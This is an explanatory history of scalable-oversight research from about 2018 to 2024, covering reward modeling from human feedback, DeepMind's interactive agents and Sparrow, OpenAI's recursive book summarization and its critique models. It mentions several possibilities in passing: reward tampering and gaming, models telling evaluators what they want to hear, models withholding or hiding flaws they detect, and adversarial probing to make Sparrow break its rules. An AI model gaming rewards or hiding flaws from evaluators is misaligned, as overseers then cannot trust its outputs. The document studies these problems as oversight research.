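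Kazantzidis and colleagues had a person play the driving game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and crash on purpose. The person then compared pairs of clips from this imagined play and said whether each clip was safe. The method gives safety more weight through the label μ in the Bradley–Terry loss. In one example, μ is 1 if the user prefers a clip because the other is unsafe, and 0.75 if both are safe and one is better. With μ = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the preferred clip's total reward is about 1.1 points higher than the other's. With μ = 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart.

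In tests with real users, this took much less computation than other ways of generating the clips and sometimes produced better driving. Asking about safety could make the agent safer, though it sometimes reduced performance or worsened another aspect of safety. If both clips are unsafe, the simplest version of the method records a tie, so the reward model does not learn which accident is worse. A more detailed version lets the user rank dangers by severity, for example by putting collisions above potholes.

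When a person generates the clips, they play before there is a reward model, so they can demonstrate the dangers they think of but cannot search for behavior that the model will overrate. ReQueST does search for behavior with high predicted reward, which can reveal mistakes that nobody expected, but the user has to be available for several rounds of questions.

All of these methods that rely on people also assume that a person who sees a danger will recognize it, which is reasonable for cliffs and potholes. But Rahtz and colleagues warned that future AI systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognize. Reddy and colleagues wrote that a user might be unable to judge tasks such as managing public transit or planning a series of drug treatments, and suggested using ReQueST within recursive reward modeling or amplification. An assistant agent could then point out,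 for example, that two drugs in an imagined treatment plan interact badly, and the user could label the plan unsafe before any patient received it.

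## Interactive and dialogue agents at DeepMind, 2020–2022

Rahtz and colleagues could check what their agent had learned by counting the apples it had eaten. Most requests people make of each other can't be checked with a count. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box." Putting the ball inside the box would technically bring it closest, but the speaker probably wants it next to the box. Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind researchers trained agents to carry out requests like this and to hold conversations, with people's judgment as the only real measure of success.

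### Learning by imitation in a playhouse

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes the Playroom, a simulated 3D space with toys and furniture where two people each control a robot. One, the setter, receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects," looks around and types an instruction. The other, the solver, carries it out. The group recorded 610,608 of these episodes and trained agents to imitate them.

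The researchers wanted to use human feedback eventually but argued against starting with it. If an untrained agent satisfies one request in 1,000, a rater has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success. The rater could compare bad attempts with worse ones, as in the 2017 experiments, but the group expected progress to stall and the number of judgments needed to become impractical. An agent that already behaves roughly like a person succeeds and fails often enough for feedback to be useful.

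The best agent in the 2020 experiments used a learned reward that was not based on feedback. A second network learned to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent, and the agent earned reward for behavior that this network classified as human. Raters judged this agent successful in 57% of recorded episodes, compared with 20% for an agent trained by plain imitation and over 90% for people.

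A year later, the team moved to a larger environment, the Playhouse, and recorded almost three years' worth of play in five-minute episodes. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that the new agent succeeded in just over 70% of live interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail. This was 75% of the human success rate.

The team also wrote programs to score simple tasks automatically, which showed how hard it would be to write a reward function for the Playhouse. A program that expects the answer "blue" marks "cyan" or "sky blue" as wrong. Correcting the scoring rule for counting questions could change an agent's measured score by up to 30%. The researchers used these programs only for testing and planned to explore learning from rewards in later work.

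### Comparing moments within an episode

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) added the human feedback in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People could not easily compare clips from two Playhouse episodes, because the episodes may have different rooms, instructions and conversations. Even two episodes that started from the same point would soon diverge as their conversations developed. The researchers therefore had people compare different moments of the same episode.

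Annotators scrolled through a recording from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or error. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress. Picking up something else or knocking objects over counted as an error. If the solver spoke, annotators marked whether each remark was correct and relevant. The researchers collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode, and usually had only one person annotate each episode.

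Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry turns these marks into comparisons. The reward model takes in everything the solver has seen and heard up to time t and outputs a number U(t), called the utility. If all the marks between an earlier time s and a later time t are positive, the method assumes that the annotator prefers the situation at t, and if they are all negative, the situation at s. It then applies the usual Bradley–Terry formula, with the two utilities in place of the clips' total rewards. It skips pairs with both kinds of mark in between. If there are no marks, a separate loss term pushes the two utilities closer together.

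Suppose the solver picks up the duck after 20 seconds, enters the bedroom after 35 and puts the duck on the floor after 50. The annotator marks the first two events as progress and the third as an error. The method then learns that the situation at 40 seconds is better than at 10 or 60, but it does not compare 10 seconds with 60. If the utilities are U(10) = 0, U(40) = 2 and U(60) = 1, the model gives an 88% chance that the annotator prefers the situation at 40 seconds to the one at 10, and a 73% chance that they prefer it to the one at 60.

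Fourteen positive marks divide an episode into 15 stretches. Each stretch counts as better than every earlier one, which gives 105 comparisons to learn from. If positive and negative marks alternate, only the 14 pairs of neighboring stretches can be compared.

The reward model's output also has to depend on what the setter asked for, because a solver that neatly puts a duck on a shelf has usually failed if the setter asked for a book. For about a third of the episodes, the researchers created an artificial failure by swapping in an instruction or a solver's remark from another episode.

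### Training the policy

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility. In the duck example, the agent gains 2 points between 10 and 40 seconds and loses 1 by the end. Potential-based shaping, which would have prevented the CoastRunners boat from gaining reward by going in circles, has a similar form. An agent that repeatedly picks up the duck and drops it gains nothing if it loses as many points with each drop as it gains with each pickup. But U depends on the whole episode so far, not just the current state, so the gains and losses are not guaranteed to cancel.

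Abramson and colleagues started with an agent trained by imitation, then added reinforcement learning while continuing to train it on human recordings. For each practice episode, the software rebuilt a recorded room and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. This removed the need for a live setter, but a replayed setter cannot respond if the agent asks which duck to pick up.

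The researchers also tried replacing the recordings with setter agents trained to imitate people giving instructions. Solvers trained with these agents did as well in live tests as those trained with recordings, but worse on a set of difficult scenarios. The setter agents gave the solver more tasks to practice on but did not help anyone judge how well it had done them.

### Results with and without human feedback

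In live five-minute tests, people gave the new agent instructions or asked it questions, then reported whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than an agent trained by imitation alone. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time.

Live tests vary from person to person, so the team also tested agents on a fixed set of 162 difficult scenarios, a method it had introduced in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). Each agent continued every scenario ten times, and people judged the recordings. The agent trained with feedback did better than an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on the programs' automatic scores did well on the tasks those programs covered but poorly on these scenarios, so a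 reward learned from people was more useful than an exact reward for a narrower set of tasks.

Feedback improved the agent's movement more than its conversation. It roughly doubled the success rate on a simple task that involved putting one object next to another. To test whether further feedback would help, the researchers collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked the imitation agent to build a tower, trained a reward model on them and used it to train a new agent. They then repeated the process with 66,000 episodes from the new agent. The agent from the second round did better than the one from the first and scored higher than people. This fits Assumption 2, since people who are bad at stacking simulated blocks can still see whether a tower is standing.

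The main experiment froze the reward model before reinforcement learning began. Frozen reward models had led to reward gaming in several Atari games, but here the agent's success in interactions with people rose along with its predicted reward. One likely reason is that the agent started close to the behavior that people had annotated and continued to imitate human players, whereas those Atari agents started from scratch. Abramson and colleagues still expect such reward models to need new annotations as the policy changes.

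Annotating moments also has drawbacks. Every mark counts equally, however important the event, and annotators may find it easier to judge the next few seconds than a long plan. Suppose a solver has to take a vase off the shelf to make room for the duck. If annotators usually mark moving unrelated objects as an error, the agent may learn to leave the vase alone and never finish the task. Abramson and colleagues call such agents myopic and suggest collecting judgments of longer interactions, although this would provide fewer judgments to learn from.

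### Sparrow's rules and preferences

DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow answered questions and could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and collected two kinds of feedback (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022).

In the first task, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies. These choices trained a preference reward model. In the second task, called adversarial probing, raters received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice," tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. These reports trained a rule reward model to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule.

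During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward combined the preference score, the average score across the rules, and a programmed reward for valid and concise replies. The two learned scores can conflict, because an agent that refuses every request breaks few rules but is not very useful. When Glaese and colleagues trained an agent on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often. People preferred the replies of Sparrow, which was trained with both rewards, to those of the baseline models, and Sparrow broke the chosen rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. It did not improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice.

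The rules divide the evaluation into parts, as Leike and colleagues had suggested for novels, although people did the checking. In one experiment, raters judged the same conversations against specific rules and against a general rule forbidding harmful statements. Their agreement was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Specific rules also made it easier to train a network to recognize violations. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a model that considered each rule separately ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a single classifier of harm.

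But specific rules can leave gaps, as Leike and colleagues had warned. When people probed for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. Glaese and colleagues had not intended their list of rules to be complete and suggested using a general rule to find what was missing.

Some problems appear only across many conversations. For example, Sparrow might never state a stereotype but rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. On one set of ambiguous questions, reinforcement learning raised the average stereotype score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is an even balance and 1 is always stereotyped. Raters who see one reply at a time can't detect these patterns. An assistant that compared thousands of replies might detect them, but Sparrow's raters didn't have one.

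### Evidence as help for the rater

Sparrow's raters got a simpler kind of help. When Sparrow searched the web, the rater saw a passage of up to about 500 characters from a page Sparrow had found. The rater could judge from the passage whether the answer was supported, without having to research the question. When Sparrow gave evidence with an answer, raters judged the answer both plausible and supported 78% of the time.

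A supported answer can still be false, because the page may be wrong or the passage may leave out important context. In a small separate check, some of the researchers looked up the facts themselves and rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The questions in those conversations were ordinary, and Glaese and colleagues note that errors are easy to find when people look for them. They also suspect that convincing search results contributed to Sparrow breaking some rules, because it could find web pages that supported medical claims or even stereotypes.

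This is the closest either system came to having a trained agent help the evaluator. However, the help came from the agent under evaluation, which wrote the search query and had learned from raters' preferences. Such an agent has an incentive to present evidence that makes its answer look good. In the 2018 proposal, a separately trained assistant could instead search for evidence against the answer or report that a quotation was out of context.

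Glaese and colleagues saw this as a direction for future work. They cited the papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, and said they had chosen dialogue partly to gain experience using it for supervision. To explain why supervision might need discussion, they reproduced an argument among themselves about one of Sparrow's replies. A user had asked for help finding a boyfriend, and Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male." One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was female, and another pointed out that it had not. A third noticed that Sparrow had not made clear that it had no gender. The researchers corrected one another in this case, but they expected that capable dialogue agents could do the same.

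### How much of the 2018 proposal DeepMind had tried

None of the DeepMind experiments described so far trained a separate agent to help the evaluator. By the end of 2022, the published work covered the proposal as follows:

| Part of the proposal | Work at DeepMind by 2022 |
|---|---|
| Training an agent on a reward model learned from people | Atari games, simulated robots, the Playhouse and Sparrow |
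| Updating the reward model as the agent changes | Atari games, the tower-building task and Sparrow |
| Feedback on situations the agent has not visited | ReQueST |
| Dividing up the evaluation | Sparrow's rules, with people doing the checking |
| Searching for failures | People probing Sparrow, plus a language model that wrote hostile questions for its training |
| Giving the evaluator help | Evidence supplied by Sparrow about its own answers |
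| Training a separate agent to help the evaluator | Not tried in these experiments |
| Using that agent's help to train another agent on a harder task | Not tried in these experiments |

The experiments with no built-in score therefore extended basic reward modeling to much richer tasks, but they did not test whether assistance lets people supervise work they could not judge alone. Glaese and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that their methods covered only harms "detectable by raters without significant help." The table covers only published experiments, so there may be unpublished attempts.

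DeepMind continued to pursue the goal. A recruitment post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, listed "help humans with supervision" among the aims of the Scalable Alignment team, which was still planning how its different lines of research would fit together. *DeepMind alignment team's strategy* described the laboratory as "doing scalable oversight based on RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and listed Sparrow among the Scalable Alignment team's projects. Google DeepMind was still working on the subject in July 2024, when its researcher Sophie Bridgers gave a talk on assisting raters, *Scalable Oversight*.

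Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. That year, OpenAI researchers published work on summarizing whole books, a task in which the evaluator did get help from trained models.

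## Summarizing whole books, 2021

In the 2018 paper's main example, assistants summarize an agent's novels so that the user does not have to read them all. A team at OpenAI, managed by Leike and Christiano, later adapted GPT-3 to summarize entire novels, using feedback from people who had not read them (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI called the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques." The project came closer than any of the DeepMind experiments to trying recursive reward modeling at scale.

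OpenAI had already used reward modeling for summarizing short texts. For *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared pairs of summaries of online posts. To compare summaries of a novel in the same way, a person would first have to read the novel.

### A tree of summaries

The length of a book was a problem for the model as well as for the person. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and the books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues therefore used a program to cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage. The program then joined neighboring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. This continued until one summary covered the whole book.

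The result is a tree, with the passages as its leaves and the final summary at the top. A summary's height is the number of levels between it and the leaves. An average book had about 200 summaries at height 0 and 20 at height 1. Each summary at height 2 combined up to eight from height 1, so the book needed three, and one at height 3 combined those into the final summary. The model therefore wrote about 224 summaries for an average book.

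Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the numbers for *Romeo and Juliet*, which is short enough to need one level fewer:

| Level | Number of texts | Total words |
|---|---:|---:|
| The play | 1 | 25,433 |
| Summaries of passages | 72 | 5,809 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 |

A passage from the middle of a book can be hard to understand on its own, so the model also received as many of the summaries it had already written at the same level as would fit. Wu and colleagues also tried giving it the preceding pages of the book, but this worked less well because GPT-3's context window was too small for them.

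Every step in the tree is the same kind of task, turning a text into a shorter one. The researchers first trained separate models for the passages and for the level above, then found that a single model for all levels worked better.

### Training from the leaves upward

Labelers first wrote summaries, which the model learned to imitate. They then compared summaries the model wrote, and the researchers used these comparisons for reward modeling, with a penalty if the policy moved too far from the imitation model. The researchers repeated this many times, collecting new comparisons of summaries from their current best policy.

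Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning could give the policy odd biases. At one point the policy strongly favored summaries that began by saying a character "reflects." The researchers therefore started each new reinforcement learning run from their latest imitation model rather than from the best policy so far.

Labelers judged whether a summary included what was important, was accurate and made sense by itself. At higher levels, they also considered whether it described the larger story instead of listing events. A longer summary can include more, so the researchers asked labelers to judge how well each summary used its length. Otherwise the model could have learned to write the longest summaries allowed.

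Each summary earned its own reward, which did not depend on the rest of the tree. Suppose the summary of one passage leaves out a clue that solves the mystery 20 chapters later. The final summary may get a low score for failing to explain the ending, but the earlier summary keeps its high score. Training could therefore teach the model to summarize a passage well, but not to keep the details that later steps would need.

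The researchers trained the lower levels first, because people cannot usefully judge a summary built from summaries that make no sense. They started with the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added the one summary at height 1 that combined them, and called this part of the tree the first subtree. Then they moved on to the full tree. They had no fixed test for moving up a level, and did so when they considered the model "good enough."

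This order resembles the one in the 2018 proposal, which depends on the first round working. The team had trouble at the lowest level, where reward modeling worked less well on the passages than it had on online posts. Wu and colleagues later thought they should have started with shorter passages, which might have given them encouraging results much sooner.

They also regretted their usual practice of having labelers work through the opening passages of a book in one sitting. This saved some reading time, but labelers remembered the earlier text, while the model had only its summaries of it. As a result, labelers sometimes judged a summary using information that the model lacked.

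### What the feedback cost

For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues did ask people to read whole books. Reading a book took a labeler over 12 hours on average and summarizing it took over an hour more, which together was over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time labelers needed for about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons in the tree, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

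These timings show a limit to Assumption 2, that judging a result is easier than producing it. Reading takes about 12 of the 13 hours, and a person comparing two finished summaries still has to read the book, so judging would save little more than an hour. The tree saves far more because it replaces most of the reading.

The fiftyfold difference is based on each person writing one summary per book. Someone who has spent 12 hours reading a book could write several, which would reduce the reading time per summary. Wu and colleagues found it difficult to get several distinct summaries from the same person, but thought that doing so might still save a substantial amount of time.

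For a single passage, labelers could compare summaries faster than they could write them. A labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read the passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which gave three comparisons for one reading and reduced the average time to 1.8 minutes per comparison, versus 6.5 minutes per written summary.

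However, a comparison provides much less information, because it records only which of two summaries is better, whereas a written summary shows the model which word to write at each point. To find out which was the better use of labelers' time, the researchers trained versions of a 6-billion-parameter model on the opening passages. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each did significantly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

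By the timings above, the 20,000 written summaries took about 2,170 hours of work, and the mixture of 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons took about 1,380. The mixture produced the better model with roughly a third less human time. Written summaries were a good way to start, but comparisons made better use of people's time once the model could write a passable summary. DeepMind's researchers had made a similar argument for teaching their Playroom agents by imitation first.

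### Ratings from people who had read the books

Wu and colleagues tested their models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, according to the book-rating website Goodreads. GPT-3's training data did not include these books, which mattered because the model could draw on that data when summarizing a famous story. When the researchers gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, including Voldemort, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort."

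Using new books did not completely solve this problem. One of the 40 was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, and a labeler noticed that the model had mentioned characters from the earlier books who do not appear in the prequel.

Two labelers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and the models' from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of the models' summaries. The researchers tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. For each size, they compared imitation on the full tree, reinforcement learning on the first subtree, and reinforcement learning on the full tree. Each model summarized every book three times, with the passages cut in different places.

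Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average for human-written summaries, and over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation for the larger model, though less so for the smaller one.

One summary that got a 6 was of *Dear Edward*, a novel about a boy who is the only survivor of a plane crash. It describes his life afterward sensibly, but says that he receives a letter from a man named Mark, who has left him $7.3 million. According to the labeler's own summary, Mark was one of the passengers, and his brother gave Edward the money. The readers still rated the model's summary 6 for accuracy. An imitation model's summary of the same book repeatedly said that Edward was famous for surviving, and got a 1.

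Other summaries got basic facts wrong. *In an Instant* is about Finn, a girl who dies in a car crash and watches over her family as a ghost. One summary that scored a 2 says the crash killed her friend Mo, but later describes Mo noticing her mother standing alone at a wedding. It also misidentifies Finn's brother as the brother of her sister's boyfriend. Wu and colleagues put confusion between characters first in their list of problems reported by labelers, which they ordered roughly by frequency and severity.

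Some summaries were accurate in places but missed the point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model also tended to focus on the early part of a book, list events without connecting them and lose track of flashbacks. It did better with nonfiction. All six nonfiction books in the test were among the 11 with the highest average ratings.

### Why training on the full tree did not help

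The first subtree covers only about the first 7,000 tokens of a book, roughly a twentieth of the average length. Models trained only on this subtree get no training on tasks above height 1, yet they summarized whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Feedback on the simplest tasks was enough for the model to summarize whole books, which is encouraging. But the result is disappointing for recursive reward modeling, because people most need assistance when giving feedback on the higher levels, and collecting that feedback brought no measurable improvement. The researchers also noticed that more training on passages generally led to better ratings at height 1, which suggests that some of the improvement at higher levels came from better summaries at lower ones.

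Wu and colleagues considered several explanations. They could not afford to tune the settings for the largest models properly. They may also have moved up the tree before the lower summaries were good enough. Labelers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the feedback was less reliable at higher levels.

The model's inputs also kept changing, because above the lowest level they are summaries written by a model. In training, these summaries usually came from an earlier model, but in use the new model works from its own, which may differ in style and in their mistakes. Wu and colleagues called this "auto-induced distributional shift" and expected it to be worst late in a book and high in the tree, but did not measure it systematically.

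Another possible explanation was that reinforcement learning spent too little time on summarizing passages of the book, the tasks at height 0. Passage summaries make up about 90% of the summaries in an average tree, but they were only about a third of the tasks in full-tree training. The best full-tree model wrote worse summaries than the best first-subtree model at lower levels and better ones at higher levels, which fits this explanation. However, the last full-tree model was worse at every level, which does not fit it well.

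The imitation model and the reward model had not become much worse on lower-level tasks, so the researchers suspected that something had gone wrong in the reinforcement learning. They had no good explanation for why more full-tree data would make the largest model worse, and could not rule out a programming error or chance. This attempt to train the higher levels failed, but the result does not show whether a better attempt would have worked.

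### Errors that labelers could not see

In 2018, Leike and colleagues had asked whether small errors would grow as one agent helped to train the next. In the book project, final summaries received significantly lower ratings than individual steps at any level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from one level to the next. The lower-level ratings also missed some of these errors, because labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that repeated a mistake from one of them still counted as accurate.

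Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice* of how such a mistake can start. In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage." They attribute this error to missing context and distinguish it from errors that compound at higher levels.

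The training method could turn the first kind of error into the second. Suppose a labeler at the next level compares a summary that includes the marriage proposal with one that leaves it out. The labeler sees the proposal in the input and has no reason to doubt it. Since a proposal is an important event in a novel, the labeler will probably prefer the summary that includes it. The reward model then learns to reward the false statement, and the policy learns to repeat it.

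The labelers' guidelines offered one way to limit this. When a passage was unclear, a summary could express doubt in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]." But this works only if the model recognizes that the passage is unclear and the next summary keeps the warning.

Some information is lost without anyone making a mistake. A detail in chapter 2 of a mystery may seem trivial until chapter 30 reveals the murderer. Love or resentment may build through dozens of small moments, none important enough for a chapter summary. A labeler who judges each summary by what seems important in its own input would be right to leave these things out, yet the final summary would miss a major part of the book.

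Feedback from people who had not read the books was still useful for comparing models. Ratings of individual steps convinced the researchers that the last full-tree model was worse, before people who had read the 40 books rated its summaries. But this feedback was a poor guide to the quality of a final summary, because it did not count errors carried over from earlier steps.

### How far this was recursive reward modeling

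Wu and colleagues say their method can be considered a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher-level ones. The lower-level summaries let a labeler make three comparisons of higher-level ones in 10 to 15 minutes, even at the top of the tree, where each summary covered an entire book.

But the model also had only the lower summaries to work from. In the 2018 proposal, the user divides up only the evaluation, but in the book project a program divided up the task itself. This makes the project at least as close to iterated amplification as to recursive reward modeling, and Wu and colleagues describe it as a version of both.

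It also means that the labelers never had to judge a model that had more information than they did, because at each step they could see the model's whole input, which was at most 2,048 tokens. A person can read that much and compare two summaries of it without help. Each round of feedback was therefore basic reward modeling on a short text, and the recursion was in how the program produced the texts.

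The assistants in the 2018 example also had different jobs, whereas in the book project one model did the same job at every level. A model that tended to confuse characters would do so both in the summaries the labeler relied on and in the ones the labeler was judging. The program divided books mainly by length, so nobody had to decide which aspects of a book to check, and the project did not test that part of the proposal.

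Wu and colleagues describe a version closer to the proposal, in which labelers would judge each summary against the part of the book it covered. They would use the lower-level summaries for help and check the original text when necessary. The researchers found this appealing but began with the simpler version because GPT-3 could not take in enough text, and the change would have required more complicated software and made the labelers' work harder.

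A labeler who could check the book might have corrected the mistake about the marriage proposal. But the paper describes how labelers might do this when the summaries are contradictory or confusing, and a proposal in a Jane Austen novel wouldn't seem to be either. To catch this mistake, the labeler would have to check statements that seem plausible, or have an assistant that looks for errors in the summaries.

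An assistant that answers questions might also help more than one that writes general summaries. In a small test, the researchers judged that their ordinary summaries gave correct answers to only 10 of 100 questions about books and films. Adding the question to the instructions at every step of the tree raised the number to 29, but the model had to go through the whole tree again for each question.

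Later researchers kept the tree of summaries but usually dropped the training and instead instructed a language model to summarize and merge. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify false statements. They gave Llama 3.1 models passages from the original text at each merge, either together with the lower summaries or instead of them. The resulting summaries of novels and court documents generally scored higher on automatic measures of accuracy and quality. This supports going back to the source, although here the model did so without human labelers.

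Much longer context windows have since made the tree unnecessary for many books. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels, each from its full text in a single prompt, and found that most gave more weight to the endings than human writers did. Even with larger windows, summaries of novels still contain false statements, according to *LongNovel* (2026). A person needs 12 hours to read a book whatever the window size, so someone who wants to judge such a summary without reading the novel still needs help.

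## Recursive reward modeling in OpenAI's plan, 2021–2024

In March 2022, about a year after joining OpenAI, Leike began a series of essays about the approach to alignment that excited him most. The first argued for recursive reward modeling, and by August OpenAI had made the idea part of its published strategy.

### The three pillars

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, divided the work into three "pillars": training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI systems, and training them to do alignment research.

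The first pillar was basic reward modeling. Training InstructGPT this way had taken about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. But OpenAI did not expect the method to be enough for systems whose work people could not judge, because such systems might learn to give evaluators the answers they wanted to hear.

OpenAI meant the second pillar to solve this problem. It described its main direction as "based on RRM" (recursive reward modeling) and gave three examples of models it had trained to assist evaluators. One wrote the chapter summaries in the book project, another browsed the web and supported its answers with quotes and links, and a third wrote critical comments on summaries. OpenAI was also preparing coding tasks that people could not evaluate reliably without help.

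The first two examples fit the 2018 proposal only loosely. The chapter summaries were also input to the book model, and the quotes, like Sparrow's, supported answers from the same model that provided them. The critical comments are closer to the proposal because they point out weaknesses.

### From assisting evaluators to automating research

The third pillar changed the purpose of recursive reward modeling. In 2018, Leike and his co-authors had regarded any method that would not scale far beyond human ability as a stopgap. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, Leike wrote that he had stopped looking for a once-and-for-all solution after the rise of large language models. He now wanted to build a system just capable enough to make faster progress on alignment than people could. People would then review its research instead of producing their own.

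He wrote that recursive reward modeling "won't scale indefinitely" but only had to work well enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. He also relaxed the 2018 requirement that alignment should not reduce performance. A company that uses an automated researcher internally does not have to sell it in competition with less aligned systems, so it can accept one that is slower or more expensive.

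Even the recursion became less important. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike sorted tasks into levels. People can judge level 1 tasks alone, level 2 tasks with help from an assistant trained on level 1 tasks, and so on. He agreed with a listener that level 2 would already get researchers very far. They could get any alignment research free of flaws that a person could confirm after an assistant pointed them out.

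In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to carry out this plan, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems vastly smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work.

Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he wanted to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people did only 1% of the work on each project, the same staff could complete up to 100 times as many projects. The automated researcher would first work out how to align its own successor, rather than a superintelligence, and that successor could then take on harder problems.

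Leike thought the system could do all this through small tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment. A person would reward a suggestion that looked promising, without waiting years to see where it led. But this relies on people recognizing good research directions, and Leike noted that alignment experts disagree about which ones are promising.

The team lasted less than a year. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team that month.

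### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI researchers had tested the second pillar before the company published its plan. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. For example, one critique was that a summary placing a story in a medieval kingdom should mention that the setting was a video game. Labelers looked for as many flaws as they could, and found about 50% more with eight critiques from the model than alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeler had planted and tried to make hard to detect. Labelers found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% with critiques.

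Labelers might have reported more flaws because they accepted false critiques. To check this, the people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether each reported flaw was valid. The share judged valid was almost the same with help (71%) as without it (73%), while the average number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this a surprisingly strong result, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He also offered a possible explanation, that the labelers might not have been very careful. The texts were short enough to read in full, but the researchers had told labelers to read only as much as they needed. The largest increase was in the number of minor flaws found. The result therefore shows that critiques can make people more thorough, which is easier than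 helping them judge something they could not otherwise judge.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model mentioned all the flaws it could detect, by comparing how well it could tell whether a summary had a flaw with how well it could describe one. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models got larger, which suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. An evaluator who relies on such a model may approve a summary that the model would classify as flawed.

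Leike found this gap smaller than he had expected, and his team had trouble producing a clear example of it in simple tasks or in code. But he worried that it did not shrink in larger models. He told Filan that a small gap would be reassuring even if a model had hidden a flaw on purpose, because a copy of the model should recognize the flaw and report it.

This test depends on whether training can bring out information the model already contains. Leike thought it could, with a reasonable amount of data. He imagined a model in which a single neuron indicated whether a piece of code was bad. If each labeled example ruled out half of the remaining neurons, 20 examples would be enough to find the right one among a million. He acknowledged that real networks spread information over many neurons, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

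### Critiques of code

The 2022 model had learned to write critiques by imitating people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead used reward modeling to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, described each bug and ranked several critiques of the code. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

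Planting bugs made the feedback more reliable because the contractors who hid them knew what a good critique should mention. Someone reading unfamiliar code may not notice what a critique has missed. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

Critics that raised more points found more real bugs, but also reported more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance by generating 28 critiques of each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of:

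reward model score + w × number of passages criticized

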